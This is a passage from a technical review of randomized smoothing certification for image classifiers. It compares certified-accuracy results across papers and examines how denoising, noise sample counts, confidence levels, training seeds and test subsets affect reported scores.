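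Denoising takes much longer than classification. Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds on one graphics card to denoise 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image, and 11 seconds to classify them with a ResNet-50. At that speed, DensePure's 400 denoiser runs per copy would take about 61 hours per image, or 3.5 years for 500 images at one noise level. Researchers therefore cut n on ImageNet to 10,000, a tenth of the 2019 value, which makes the certified radii smaller. They also certify fewer images, which makes the percentages less precise.

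### One pipeline, several scores

Later papers use the method of Carlini and colleagues as a baseline, and most rerun it. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for the untuned pipeline with one denoising step, at the best σ for each radius. Sun and colleagues ran this pipeline as the baseline for Dual Randomized Smoothing. They do not state the number of test images, but their percentages have two decimals, which is consistent with using the full set of 10,000.

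| Source | Classifier | n | Test images | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | ViT | 100,000 | 10,000 | 88.1 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues | ViT | 100,000 | 500 | 88.0 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | ViT | 10,000 | Probably 10,000 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 38.2 | 28.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 500 | 79.0 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
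| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 10,000 | 500 | 78.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |

The baseline at r = 0.5 ranges from 45% to 63%. The two lowest figures are low because both teams replaced the ViT with a ResNet-110 to match older methods. Their results agree to within about two points at every radius.

The ViT results are harder to explain. Xiao and colleagues state that they used the same diffusion model and classifier as the original, and they match its accuracy at r = 0 almost exactly. But their accuracy at r = 0.5 is 6.8 points lower, and the random choice of 500 images would typically shift that figure by only about two points. Sun and colleagues' accuracy is 6.0 points lower, and their smaller n should account for only about one point of that. Neither group discusses the gap.

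On ImageNet, one re-run gave higher certified accuracy than the original and another gave lower. The table shows results for σ = 0.5, all with n = 10,000. BEiT large is a transformer with 305 million parameters, and BEiT-v2 base is a related model with 87 million.

| Source | Classifier | Test images | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT large | 1,000 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 |
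| Xiao and colleagues | BEiT large | 500 | 77.2 | 71.8 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | BEiT large | Probably 500 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base | 100 | 73 | 62 | 54 | 40 |

At r = 1.5, the three BEiT large figures span 12 points, far more than the typical half-point gap between repeats of noise-trained networks. The different test images could explain a few of those points, but probably not all 12.

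The size of DensePure's improvement depends on which baseline figure is used. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5, DensePure certifies 64.6% of images, which is 8.4 points above the baseline as Xiao and colleagues measured it but only 1.6 above the published figure. On ImageNet at r = 1.5, the gain is 7.6 points over their measurement and 16.5 over the published figure. Their measurements are the better comparison because they ran both methods with the same n and the same number of images. But the size of the gain remains uncertain until someone can explain why their baseline measurements differ from the published figures.

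*DensePure* and *DiffSmooth* share three authors, but *DiffSmooth* copies the published ImageNet baseline for BEiT instead of using the higher re-run. At r = 1.5, *DiffSmooth*'s certified accuracy of 53.0% is 14.9 points above the published figure and 6.0 points above the re-run.

*DensePure* also gives two different BEiT baselines for ImageNet at σ = 0.25. At r = 0, the baseline is 82.0% in the main results and 77.0% in a comparison of classifiers. The comparison's figures are all whole percentages, so they may come from about 100 images.

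### Better smoothing or a better classifier

Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at r = 0.5, 14 percentage points more than the best earlier result in their comparison. But their classifier was BEiT large, which is much bigger than the ResNet-50 used in most of the earlier methods and was pretrained on more images. To separate the denoiser's effect from the classifier's, somebody has to train BEiT large on noisy images and certify it without a denoiser.

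Zhang and colleagues report this comparison for three classifiers. Their method, DiffSmooth, combines the two approaches. It denoises the image, makes 21 copies with a smaller amount of fresh noise added to each, and averages the predictions of a network trained on noisy images. Entries are certified accuracy in per cent at the best σ for each radius.

| Dataset and classifier | Base classifier | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
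|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Noise-trained | 75.0 | 42.8 | 23.0 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| | Denoise, then classify | 79.0 | 45.8 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| | DiffSmooth | 78.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Noise-trained | 66.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| | Denoise, then classify | 67.4 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 |
| | DiffSmooth | 66.2 | 57.8 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 28.6 |
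| ImageNet, BEiT large | Noise-trained | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| | Denoise, then classify | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| | DiffSmooth | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 |

With the classifier fixed, the untuned denoising pipeline gains at most four points at small radii and loses up to about six at large ones. Replacing a noise-trained ResNet-50 with a noise-trained BEiT adds 21.6 points at r = 0.5. Nearly all of the 14-point ImageNet improvement therefore comes from the classifier and its pretraining. The BEiT comparison is less exact than the others because its denoising row uses published results, which were measured on different test images and at a higher classifier resolution (512 pixels instead of 224).

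The pipeline still saves a lot of training because one diffusion model works at every σ, whereas the noise-trained BEiT needed 30 epochs at each noise level.

DiffSmooth's gains are much larger, 7 to 15 points for BEiT from r = 0.5 to 1.5, and a better classifier cannot explain them. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, since DiffSmooth makes 21 predictions for each noisy copy. Zhang and colleagues also ran DiffSmooth on BEiT with 2,000 noisy copies and five predictions each, matching the plain pipeline's 10,000 predictions. This version certified 75.6% at r = 0.5 and 40.1% at r = 1.5, which reduced its lead to 4.5 and 2.0 points. It also runs the denoiser only a fifth as often, and the resulting lower n reduces certified accuracy most at large radii.

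Without the fresh noise, DiffSmooth's noise-trained BEiT receives denoised images unlike those it trained on, and accuracy at r = 0.5 falls from 77.2% to 60.2%.

Tuning on denoised images also helps when the classifier stays the same. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 57.0% at r = 0.5 and 42.8% at r = 1.0 for a tuned ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The best noise-trained ResNet-110 networks do about as well at r = 0.5, but SmoothAdv's best result without extra images is 38% at r = 1.0. The pipeline's advantage over carefully trained networks of the same design is therefore mainly at the larger radius, and it requires a 50-million-parameter denoiser.

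### The leading results

Hedayatnia and colleagues tune the classifier adversarially. For each training image, they draw random noise and change it by one gradient step so that the classifier does worse on the denoised image. They then train the classifier on that denoised image. Certification still uses one denoising step and no vote.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the tuned ResNet-110's certified accuracy from 57.0% to 62.8% at r = 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at r = 1.0, with n = 10,000 and 500 test images. The four published accuracies, from r = 0.25 to r = 1.0, are all listed with the same 75.2% accuracy at r = 0, so they evidently come from one network at one σ. Most rows for competing methods combine results from several networks. The SmoothAdv row in the same comparison uses 500,000 extra images but is not labeled as doing so.

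On ImageNet, the best results come from three different protocols, all with n = 10,000.

| Method | Classifier | Test images | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure (2022) | BEiT large | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| DiffSmooth (2023) | BEiT large, noise-trained | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial tuning (2025) | BEiT-v2 base | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

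Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their ImageNet results as a new state of the art, but they compare them only with the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues. DensePure has higher certified accuracy at three of the five radii. At the other two, their 2025 method leads by 1.4 and 3.2 points, or one to three images in a test set of 100. The method has a stronger claim to efficiency, because it comes close to DensePure's accuracy with a smaller classifier and one denoiser run per noisy copy instead of 400.

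## The number of noise samples and the confidence level

Cutting n to 10,000, as the denoising papers do on ImageNet, lowers certified accuracy even when the network, the noise and the test images stay the same. The loss is usually small at small radii, but at large radii certified accuracy can fall to zero.

### The radius cap

The most favourable outcome for CERTIFY is that all n copies receive the guessed class. If that class has probability p, this happens with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which the outcome has probability exactly α, so pⁿ = α and the bound is α^(1/n). No count can give a higher bound, so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

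σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The table gives this radius cap at α = 0.001.

| n | Highest bound on p_A | Radius cap | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

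The cap comes from the amount of evidence, not the network, so it applies even to a classifier that returns the same class for every image and whose true radius is infinite. The cap rises slowly with the number of noisy copies, n. The bound leaves an error probability of about 6.9/n, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1/α. Ten times as many copies reduce that error tenfold, but the radius grows by only 0.5σ to 1σ because the normal distribution has such thin tails. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 copies, whereas the formula gives about 218,000.

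Re-running the 2019 CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25 with n = 1,000 will therefore give a certified accuracy of zero at r = 0.75, where the original table has 25%. At σ = 0.50 with the same n, it will be zero at r = 1.25 and r = 1.5, where the table has 14% and 8%.

With n = 10,000, a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.25 is possible but much harder to reach than with n = 100,000. The base classifier may mislabel at most 3 of the 10,000 copies (0.03%), compared with about 100 of 100,000 (0.10%). The number of copies also affects published results. In the comparison for Dual Randomized Smoothing, which used n = 10,000, fixed noise at σ = 0.5 has zero certified accuracy at r = 1.75 because the largest radius that can be certified is 1.60. With 100,000 copies that limit would be 1.91, and some images would probably have been certified at 1.75.

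The number of noise samples still varies widely. Papers from 2024 used between 1,000 and 100,000, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* used 10,000 in 2025. In 2026, Lin and colleagues gave 10,000 to 100,000 as the typical range.

### Images below the cap

The base classifier misclassifies at least a few noisy copies of most images. The next table shows the lower bound on p_A and the resulting radius for four observed shares of the guessed class, again at α = 0.001. The last column gives the radius if p_A were known to equal the observed share.

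| Observed share | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44, abstains | 0.551, 0.13σ | 0.585, 0.21σ | 0.595, 0.24σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.9 | 0.775, 0.76σ | 0.867, 1.11σ | 0.890, 1.23σ | 0.897, 1.26σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 0.911, 1.35σ | 0.976, 1.98σ | 0.987, 2.21σ | 0.989, 2.29σ | 2.33σ |
| 1 | 0.933, 1.50σ | 0.993, 2.46σ | 0.9993, 3.20σ | 0.99993, 3.81σ | No limit |

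Cutting n from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the radius of the image in the last row by 1.35σ, far more than for any other image. The image at 0.6 loses only 0.11σ, but that is almost half of its radius. The images in between lose 12% to 14% of their radius.

Certified accuracy at radius r falls when an image's certified radius drops below r. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, an image passes if the network classifies about 97.9% of its noisy copies correctly with n = 100,000, 98.2% with n = 10,000, or 99.1% with n = 1,000. Reducing n therefore lowers certified accuracy by the percentage of test images that meet the old threshold but not the new one, which differs from network to network.

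More copies only improve the estimate of p_A. Raising p_A itself requires a better base classifier. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) compares the two using a statistical model fitted to one image. From a baseline of one network and 1,000 copies, increasing the number of copies to 50,000 raised the expected radius by 28%, while averaging the outputs of 50 networks instead raised it by 191%.

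### Measured losses

In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured how n affects the average certified radius of the released 2019 networks. They certified every twentieth CIFAR-10 test image at α = 0.001.

| σ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 | 19% |
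| 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 14% |
| 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 | 13% |

They describe the loss as around 20% at every noise level, but in their figures it shrinks steadily as σ rises. The radius cap explains the trend. An image whose copies all agree loses 23% of its radius when n falls from 10,000 to 1,000, while one with an observed share of 0.9 or 0.99 loses about 10%. Low noise produces more images whose copies all agree.

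Their theory misses this because it replaces the Clopper–Pearson bound with the normal approximation

p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)

where z is 3.09 at α = 0.001. Averaged over a test set, the share of the ideal radius that survives is then about 1 − Θz/√n, with Θ between 1.64 and 2 depending on how p_A varies across images. This predicts a loss of 11% to 14% between n = 10,000 and n = 1,000, whatever the noise. But as p_A approaches 1, the subtracted term goes to zero and the approximation has no cap, so it underestimates the loss at low noise.

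Seferis and colleagues also derive that, if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, certified accuracy falls by at most z/√n, which is 9.8 percentage points at n = 1,000. The measured losses, averaged over radii, stayed below this limit, but the loss at a single radius can far exceed it. For example, the network at σ = 0.25 loses all 25 points of its certified accuracy at r = 0.75.

The ImageNet figures of Seferis and colleagues are harder to interpret. Between the columns for n = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the average radius falls by 30% at σ = 0.25, 18% at σ = 0.50 and 24% at σ = 1.00. An average loss of 30% is implausible, because an image at the cap loses only 23%, and the images that lose a larger share have very small radii, so they contribute little to the average. According to the accompanying text, the ImageNet reduction starts from 100,000 copies, so the column heading may be wrong.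 An image at the cap would lose 35% from that starting point.

Zhai and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 weights with n = 100,000, ten times the number of noise samples used here. At σ = 0.25 they report an ACR of 0.416, against 0.385 here, which is about the gap one would expect from the difference in n. At σ = 0.50, however, they report 0.491, against 0.501 here. Using fewer samples cannot systematically raise the average radius, so the two measurements must differ in something else, perhaps the test images or the treatment of wrong predictions.

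#### Projections from a single set of copies

To plot certified accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 for several values of n, Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of every image once. They then kept the class proportions fixed and entered different values of n into the Clopper–Pearson formula, rather than drawing new samples for each n.

The projection accounts for the wider uncertainty of a smaller sample but not for random variation in the counts. If p_A is 0.9, the class will typically get between 87 and 93 of the 100 copies in a real run, and the radius will lie between about 0.63σ and 0.90σ. The projection gives 0.76σ every time. Much of this variation averages out over 500 images, so the curves are a reasonable guide to average accuracy but a poor guide to how much an individual radius will vary in a re-run. For values of n above 100,000, the projection also assumes that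 if all of an image's copies agreed, any further copies would agree too.

### Why α matters less than n

Cohen and colleagues also varied α with n fixed at 100,000 and found that certified accuracy barely moved. The arithmetic shows why.

| α | Cap, n = 1,000 | Cap, n = 100,000 | Radius at an observed share of 0.99, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.60σ | 3.91σ | 2.30σ |
| 0.001 | 2.46σ | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
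| 0.0001 | 2.36σ | 3.74σ | 2.28σ |

The cap depends on α only through log α, so raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 has the same effect on the cap as drawing 1.5 times as many copies. Below the cap, the same increase lowers z, the number of standard errors to subtract, from 3.09 to 2.33. With 100,000 copies, the standard error is so small that this hardly changes the radius.

A mismatch in α is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of several points, unless n is small or the radius is close to the cap. It still changes the strength of the guarantee. Over 10,000 test images, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 10 with α = 0.001 and at most 100 with α = 0.01.

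### The first guess and abstentions

With n0 = 100 copies for the first guess, a class's single rival gets a higher count about 2% of the time if p_A = 0.6 and about 13% of the time if p_A = 0.55, not counting ties. The resulting abstentions can lower certified accuracy at r = 0, but n0 has almost no effect at larger radii. For an image classified consistently enough to be certified at r = 0.25 with σ = 0.25, even n0 = 10 gives a wrong guess or a tie at most 1.3% of the time.

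Seferis and colleagues' published pseudocode has no n0 and takes both the guess and the count from one batch. This makes no practical difference when one class clearly dominates, because that class would be the most common in any batch, but it removes the protection that fresh copies provide when two classes are nearly tied.

The larger sample has more effect on abstentions. The procedure abstains unless the base classifier assigns the guessed class to at least 66 of 100 noisy copies, about 55% of 1,000, 51.6% of 10,000 or 50.5% of 100,000.

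Cohen and colleagues have a second procedure, PREDICT, which returns a class without a radius and abstains less often. It compares the top class with the runner-up and does not require the top class to win a majority. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 they obtained these results, in per cent:

| Copies in PREDICT | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 23 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
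| 10,000 | 69 | 30 | 1 |

CERTIFY with 100,000 copies gives 67% at r = 0 for the same noise level, so a paper can report the accuracy of one smoothed classifier as 67% or 69%, depending on the procedure. Most abstentions at n = 100 are on images that the classifier gets wrong anyway.

### Bounds that use the runner-up

The form of the theorem with both p_A and p_B can certify some images on which CERTIFY abstains. Suppose the top class has probability 0.45, the runner-up has 0.20, and many other classes share the rest. With exact probabilities, this form gives a radius of 0.36σ.

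In practice, the second probability also needs a confidence bound, and the two bounds must share α. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of bounds, giving α/1,000 for each ImageNet class. At n = 10,000, this lowers the cap on the certified radius from 3.20σ to 2.99σ, so the method can certify more images at small radii but fewer at large ones.

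The paper's own method reduces this cost by grouping classes. It works as follows:

1. Classify n0 copies and set aside the top class and the runner-up.
2. Merge all the other classes into one group.
3. While the merged group has more copies than the runner-up, take its largest class out and treat that class separately.
4. Draw n fresh copies and compute a bound for each class or group, dividing α by their number.
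5. Use the lower bound for the top class and the largest upper bound among the rest.

On ImageNet this typically leaves three to five bounds. With three bounds, the cap at n = 10,000 is 3.16σ. The experiments used 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the results are given only as curves. The standard bound did better than the full Bonferroni correction at low noise and worse at high noise. The grouped version stayed close to the better of the two.

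The paper also argues that two earlier papers were wrong to give each bound α/2. That objection holds if the same copies are also used to select the top class. If separate copies are used to select it, as in CERTIFY, α/2 is enough, because only the lower bound for the selected class and the upper bound for its strongest rival have to hold. The strongest rival is the other class with the highest true probability, which is fixed even though we don't know which class it is. The largest upper bound among the other classes is always at least as high as this rival's own, so the remaining bounds can fail without invalidating the certificate.

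A second proposal in the same paper enlarges the radius using the Lipschitz constant of the base classifier, a bound on how fast its output can change. Nobody can yet compute a tight bound for a standard network. For a 110-layer residual network trained at σ = 0.50, a search near test images gave an estimate of 19, but the provable bound was about 10 billion. The search can miss the steepest direction, so radii based on it are estimates, as the paper states. A table should not list them as certified accuracy.

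### Stopping early

Checking whether an image is robust at one preset radius r rarely requires all 100,000 copies. Horváth and colleagues therefore use a procedure with up to s stages, each of which draws a larger fresh batch. If the lower bound on p_A is high enough for r, the procedure certifies the image. If an upper bound shows that r cannot be certified, it stops. Otherwise it moves to the next stage, or abstains if that was the last stage.

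With σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of r = 0.25 requires a lower bound of 0.841 on p_A. An image with p_A = 0.99 will almost certainly pass after 1,000 noisy copies, and one with p_A = 0.6 will almost certainly fail. Only images with p_A close to 0.841 need the later stages. Horváth and colleagues report that this reduces the average number of copies by a factor of up to 55.

Repeated testing increases the chance of a false certificate, so each of the s stages uses α/s. To keep the same cap on the certifiable radius as CERTIFY with n copies, the last stage must draw n(1 + ln s/ln(1/α)) copies. With three stages and α = 0.001, that is 16% more than n. The result should then be very close to ordinary certified accuracy at r. But the procedure doesn't return a radius for each image, so a single run isn't enough to compute an ACR or a full accuracy curve.

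Confidence sequences are bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them, so sampling can stop at any point rather than only at fixed stages. Lin and colleagues compare standard sampling, Voráček's version of confidence sequences, and a method by Chen and colleagues that chooses n separately for each image, all on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. All rows use noise-trained networks, and accuracies are in per cent.

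| Sampling method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Confidence sequence | 63.6 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| n chosen per image | 61.2 | 49.9 | 39.3 | 20.0 | 6.6 |

The confidence sequence gives certified accuracy within 0.6 points of standard sampling in an eighth of the time. Choosing n separately for each image lowers certified accuracy by about two points here and three to five on ImageNet, which is enough to hide or create a lead of one training method over another.

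### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues propose a faster method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which needs almost no noisy copies. It runs the network once on the clean image and approximates the network's response to noise as linear. From this approximation it derives a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. It then draws N samples from that distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count.

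Their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 show a very large improvement. Entries are the certified accuracies they report, in per cent.

| Method | Trained on noise | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | Yes | 63.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Standard sampling | No | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Laplace-Bridged | No | 85.4 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |

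It is unclear how many noise samples the standard method used. The paper labels its results N = 100,000 but defines N as the number of Dirichlet samples, and its experiments section gives no separate n, n0 or α for the standard method. That method took 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 on ImageNet, compared with 15 and 110 seconds in 2019 on older hardware, which suggests that n was also close to 100,000. Its accuracy is consistent with this, at 1.6 to 3.2 points below the 2019 table up to r = 0.5 and equal to it, after rounding, at r = 1.0. A small n would have reduced accuracy most at the largest radius.

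An unfair budget therefore does not explain the gap. The Clopper–Pearson bound in Laplace-Bridged Smoothing applies to the wrong probability. It bounds how often the class wins under the Dirichlet distribution, but the robustness theorem needs p_A, the probability that the network returns the class on a noisy copy. Lin and colleagues prove that their approximation is accurate when the network's outputs vary little. However, their error limit contains an unspecified constant, and the method does not subtract the error limit from the Clopper–Pearson bound. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 a noisy CIFAR-10 image lies at a distance of about 28 from the original.

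Their own table shows that the approximation fails. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires p_A of at least 0.977. If 75.2% of images met that requirement, direct sampling with 100,000 copies would certify nearly all of them at a radius just below 1.0. But for networks trained without noise, direct sampling certifies only 0.8% of images at r = 0.5 and labels only 8.4% correctly at r = 0, no better than guessing among ten classes. Unless the two rows come from very different networks, the Laplace-Bridged percentages are not certified accuracies of the smoothed classifier, whatever the values of N and α.

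## Test images and random seeds

Two runs of a method with the same σ, n and α can still differ in the noise drawn at certification, the training seed and the test images. Redrawing the noise changes certified accuracy very little, but changing either the training seed or the test images can shift it by as much as the gap between published methods.

### Noise drawn at certification

Súkeník and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network and certified it seven times with identical settings, so only the noise differed. They chose σ = 0.50, where their training runs varied most. They found that the seven accuracy curves nearly coincide and concluded that certification does not need to be repeated.

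At σ = 0.50, an image with p_A = 0.977 has a radius of about 1.0. With 100,000 noisy copies, that radius varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.004. Only images within about 0.004 of the threshold are likely to switch between success and failure at r = 1.0. In the 2019 CIFAR-10 table, certified accuracy near this radius falls by 8 to 10 points per 0.25 of radius, so about 30 of the 10,000 images are that close. Their switches mostly cancel out, and the number of successes varies by about 3 images, or 0.03 percentage points. With 500 test images, certified accuracy varies by about 0.13 points, which is less than one image.

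Fixing the random seed removes most of this variation too. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) describes re-certifying a released CIFAR-10 model with a fixed seed on all 10,000 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The run took about two hours on one graphics card, and the supplement lists the result for every image.

An average over several seeds may reflect only the random noise used in certification. *RRISE* (2026) reports baselines averaged over three seeds, but every baseline uses the same trained base classifier. For standard sampling, the seeds can therefore change only the noisy copies of each image, so the average doesn't measure how much results vary when the classifier is retrained.

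### Training seeds

Súkeník and colleagues also trained nine networks at each of three noise levels. The table gives the standard deviations across the nine networks for the three possible outcomes at r = 0.

| Outcome | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.86 |
| Abstained | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1.48 |

These values must be percentage points, not percentages of the average, although the original table prints them with a per cent sign. The three outcomes add up to 100%, so the correct share cannot vary more than the other two shares combined. At σ = 0.50, the value for the correct share is 1.86, just below the other two combined (0.59 + 1.48 = 2.07). If the values were percentages of the averages that the same team measured (65.2, 16.6 and 18.2%), the correct share would vary by 1.2 points and the other two by less than 0.4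 combined, which is impossible.

Other tables in the paper list standard deviations of class-wise accuracy, such as 0.131 at σ = 0.50. These measure variation across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, not across training runs.

The curves for the nine networks differ most at r = 0 and seem to be closer together at large radii. A spread of 1.86 points therefore probably overstates the variation in certified accuracy at r = 1.0.

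On MNIST, the same team found a standard deviation of only about 0.04 points at every noise level. MNIST is therefore a poor guide to CIFAR-10, although researchers have used it as one. Jeong and Shin reported single runs in their main tables and repeated only the MNIST experiments, with five seeds. They concluded from those runs that the ACR is fairly robust to the starting weights. In the CAT-RS paper, Jeong and colleagues also ran five seeds on CIFAR-10. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ACR at σ = 0.5.

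| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.5581 ± 0.0016 | 0.5406 ± 0.0109 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.6872 ± 0.0007 | 0.7009 ± 0.0145 |
| Consistency | 1.6549 ± 0.0011 | 0.7170 ± 0.0034 |

For Gaussian training, the standard deviation of the ACR across runs is 0.1% of the mean on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. Jeong and colleagues still call the ACR quite robust and use single runs in their main comparison. Single runs are reasonable when the margin is large. For example, CAT-RS leads Consistency by 0.037 at this noise level, about eight times the standard deviation of the difference between two Consistency runs.

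These figures also help explain some of the gaps between papers. The Consistency ACRs of 0.720 and 0.716 at σ = 0.5 differ by about as much as two runs with different seeds would. The two Gaussian baselines of Sun and colleagues, 0.525 and 0.562, differ by 2.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. Seeds alone are unlikely to explain that gap but could account for part of it.

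Sun and colleagues repeated their own method with three seeds. CAT-RS appears in the last column for comparison.

| σ | ACR in main table | Mean ACR over three seeds | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.564 | 0.5613 ± 0.0022 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.7587 ± 0.0011 | 0.757 |
| 1.0 | 0.844 | 0.8434 ± 0.0003 | 0.815 |

In the main table, the method leads CAT-RS by 0.002 at σ = 0.25, but its three-seed mean is slightly behind. At σ = 1.0, the lead of 0.028 remains. The main table's value is above the mean at all three noise levels. This would happen by chance one time in eight, and would be more likely if the settings were chosen using the results of the same run.

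#### Why three seeds are too few to measure a spread

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the estimate is less than a third of the true value about one time in ten. The table shows the 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate.

| Training runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
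| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The ± 0.0011 at σ = 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true standard deviation from 0.0006 to 0.007. The upper end is more than twice Sun and colleagues' 0.003 lead over CAT-RS in their main table. The intervals in the DSRS reproduction also come from three runs, so they have the same weakness. Reporting the best of three seeds, as some papers on deterministic certified training do, would raise the expected score by about 0.85 standard deviations.

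At σ = 0.5 and r = 0, Sun and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.20 points, while Súkeník and colleagues found 1.86 across nine networks. The 95% ranges for these standard deviations only just meet, at about 1.26 points, so the number of runs does not fully explain the difference. The spread probably also depends on the training method or the number of test images.

### Test subsets

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so their ImageNet score is much less precise. If a share p of N randomly chosen images succeeds, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/N). The table gives this error in percentage points.

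| Test images | Score of 50% | Score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Sampling error from the choice of test images contributes to a gap between two teams' scores only if they certify different images. When both use the full CIFAR-10 test set, the standard error of 0.5 points measures how well the score would carry over to new images of the same kind, not how far the two scores should differ. If the teams use separate random sets of 500 images, the difference between their scores for the same network has a standard deviation of about three points. MACER's score dropped by up to 3.7 points when Jeong and Shin certified 10,000 images instead of 500, which is within two standard errors of a score based on 500.

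Several later papers certify only part of the CIFAR-10 test set. Horváth and colleagues used every twentieth image, 500 in all, and credited the 2019 paper for the choice. That subset appears only in the sample command of the 2019 paper's code. *Consistency Purification* (2024) uses 500 images balanced across the classes, and most of the denoising papers also use 500. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses 1,000 random images to save time, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* also uses 1,000.

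Balancing the classes helps very little because most of the variation is between images of the same class. With the class differences that Súkeník and colleagues measured at σ = 0.50, it would reduce the standard error on 500 images from about 2.1 to 2.0 percentage points.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a certification method without sampling, states that most smoothing evaluations use at most 1,000 images because smoothing requires so much computation. This fairly describes ImageNet results, but many CIFAR-10 papers cover the full test set.

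Two papers can each use 500 ImageNet images but not the same ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites the 2019 protocol, which takes every hundredth validation image, but draws its own 500 at random. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if the software sorts them by class, the 2019 protocol selects one image from every second class and leaves out the other 500 classes.

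Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 random ImageNet images and compared their results with figures copied from other papers. The table compares their results with those from the ensembles of Horváth and colleagues, who certified every hundredth image. The standard error treats the two sets of images as separate.

| r | Carlini and colleagues | Horváth and colleagues | Difference | Standard error |
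|---|---|---|---|---|
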